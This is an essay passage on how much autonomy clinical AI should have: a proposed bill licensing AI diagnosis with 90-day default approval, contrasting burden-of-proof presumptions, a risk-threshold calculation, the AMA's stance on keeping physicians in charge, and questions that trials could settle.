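People who lose their sight while waiting for an appointment are also harder to notice than people misdiagnosed by a machine, because nobody records the waiting list as the cause. Emanuel told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". This attitude may lead regulators to prevent machine errors even when doing so causes more delays.

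This does not justify automation wherever doctors are scarce. A bad program can do more harm than no care, particularly if no clinic is nearby to deal with the consequences. But keeping a doctor in charge is an alternative only for patients who can get a doctor.

### Who has to prove what

A bill written for American state legislatures comes close to making automation the legal default. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the Cicero Institute, a policy group, proposes that states license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, even without human supervision of each case. A company automatically receives a two-year provisional licence, based on its own sworn statement, if the state has not decided on its application within 90 days. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

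Under the 90-day rule, an application is approved if the regulator doesn't respond in time, just as the machine at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale acts if the doctor doesn't stop it in time. An understaffed agency would therefore approve the applications it had no time to read, and these might well be the most complicated ones.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, start from the opposite presumption. They treat greater autonomy as optional and want each grant of authority to rest on evidence from the place where the system will be used. If the supporting conditions fail, they want the hospital to reduce or withdraw that authority. This approach is safer for patients who already have good care, but the hospitals that most need help have the least time and staff to gather local evidence.

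Neither presumption suits every task. If Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold is applied to clinical programs, the state should be at least $H/(H+B)$ sure that a program works, where *B* is the good it does if it works as hoped and *H* is the harm if it does not. To use invented numbers, *H* might be nine times *B* for renewals of blood thinners, where patients can usually get a doctor's renewal anyway, so the state should be at least 90% sure. For eye screening in a district with no specialist, *B* might be four times *H*, and 20% would be enough. A single burden of proof for all clinical AI would therefore be too lax for the first program or too strict for the second. A pilot with prior approval can also make the state surer before it has to choose, as long as the pilot doesn't take years.

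### The American Medical Association's answer

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians "have to be in the loop". He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, and said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Emanuel's claim concerns particular cognitive tasks, so Whyte's last point doesn't refute it. If an AI made the diagnosis, a doctor could still explain it, examine the patient and help her decide what to do.

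The association's considered position is more flexible. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), released in the same month as the *JAMA* essay, accepts that tasks will change and says the aim is "not to preserve every task". It names five lasting responsibilities for physicians: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession, including by training its next generation.

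The framework doesn't name any task that doctors should hand over, or any evidence that would persuade the AMA to let a machine act alone. It also gives physicians a central role in deciding which responsibilities they keep. They know the work best, but they have an interest in the answer, as the Khoslas do. The framework also relies on doctors' independent expertise to oversee the machines, and doctors can maintain that expertise only if they keep doing some of the work that machines could take over.

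### Which disagreements evidence could settle

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a doctor's review make an AI's decisions better or worse? | Trials that randomly assign real patients to AI alone, a doctor alone or both, separately for each task |
| Can an AI get the facts from patients who are ill, frightened or forgetful? | Comparing its histories with full records and careful interviews |
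| What do patients lose when they no longer see a doctor? | Partly evidence, such as whether they take their medicine and come back, and partly how much they value being cared for by a person |
| Must a person answer for each treatment decision? | No trial, because this is a question of values |
| Is a death from a machine's error worse than a death from delay? | No trial, for the same reason |

Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, acknowledge that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they hold that, however accurate AI becomes, humans must still weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

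Evidence can still show how much harm such a principle does. Suppose a trial found that requiring a doctor's approval led to five extra deaths among 10,000 patients. Someone could reasonably think that human responsibility justifies those deaths, or that it doesn't, but would have to say so to the patients who bear the risk. People and institutions can also be accountable for a system without approving every case. A cardiologist is responsible for a defibrillator's settings without approving each shock, and a hospital could similarly be responsible for the results of a program that prescribes antibiotics, provided it could switch the program off.
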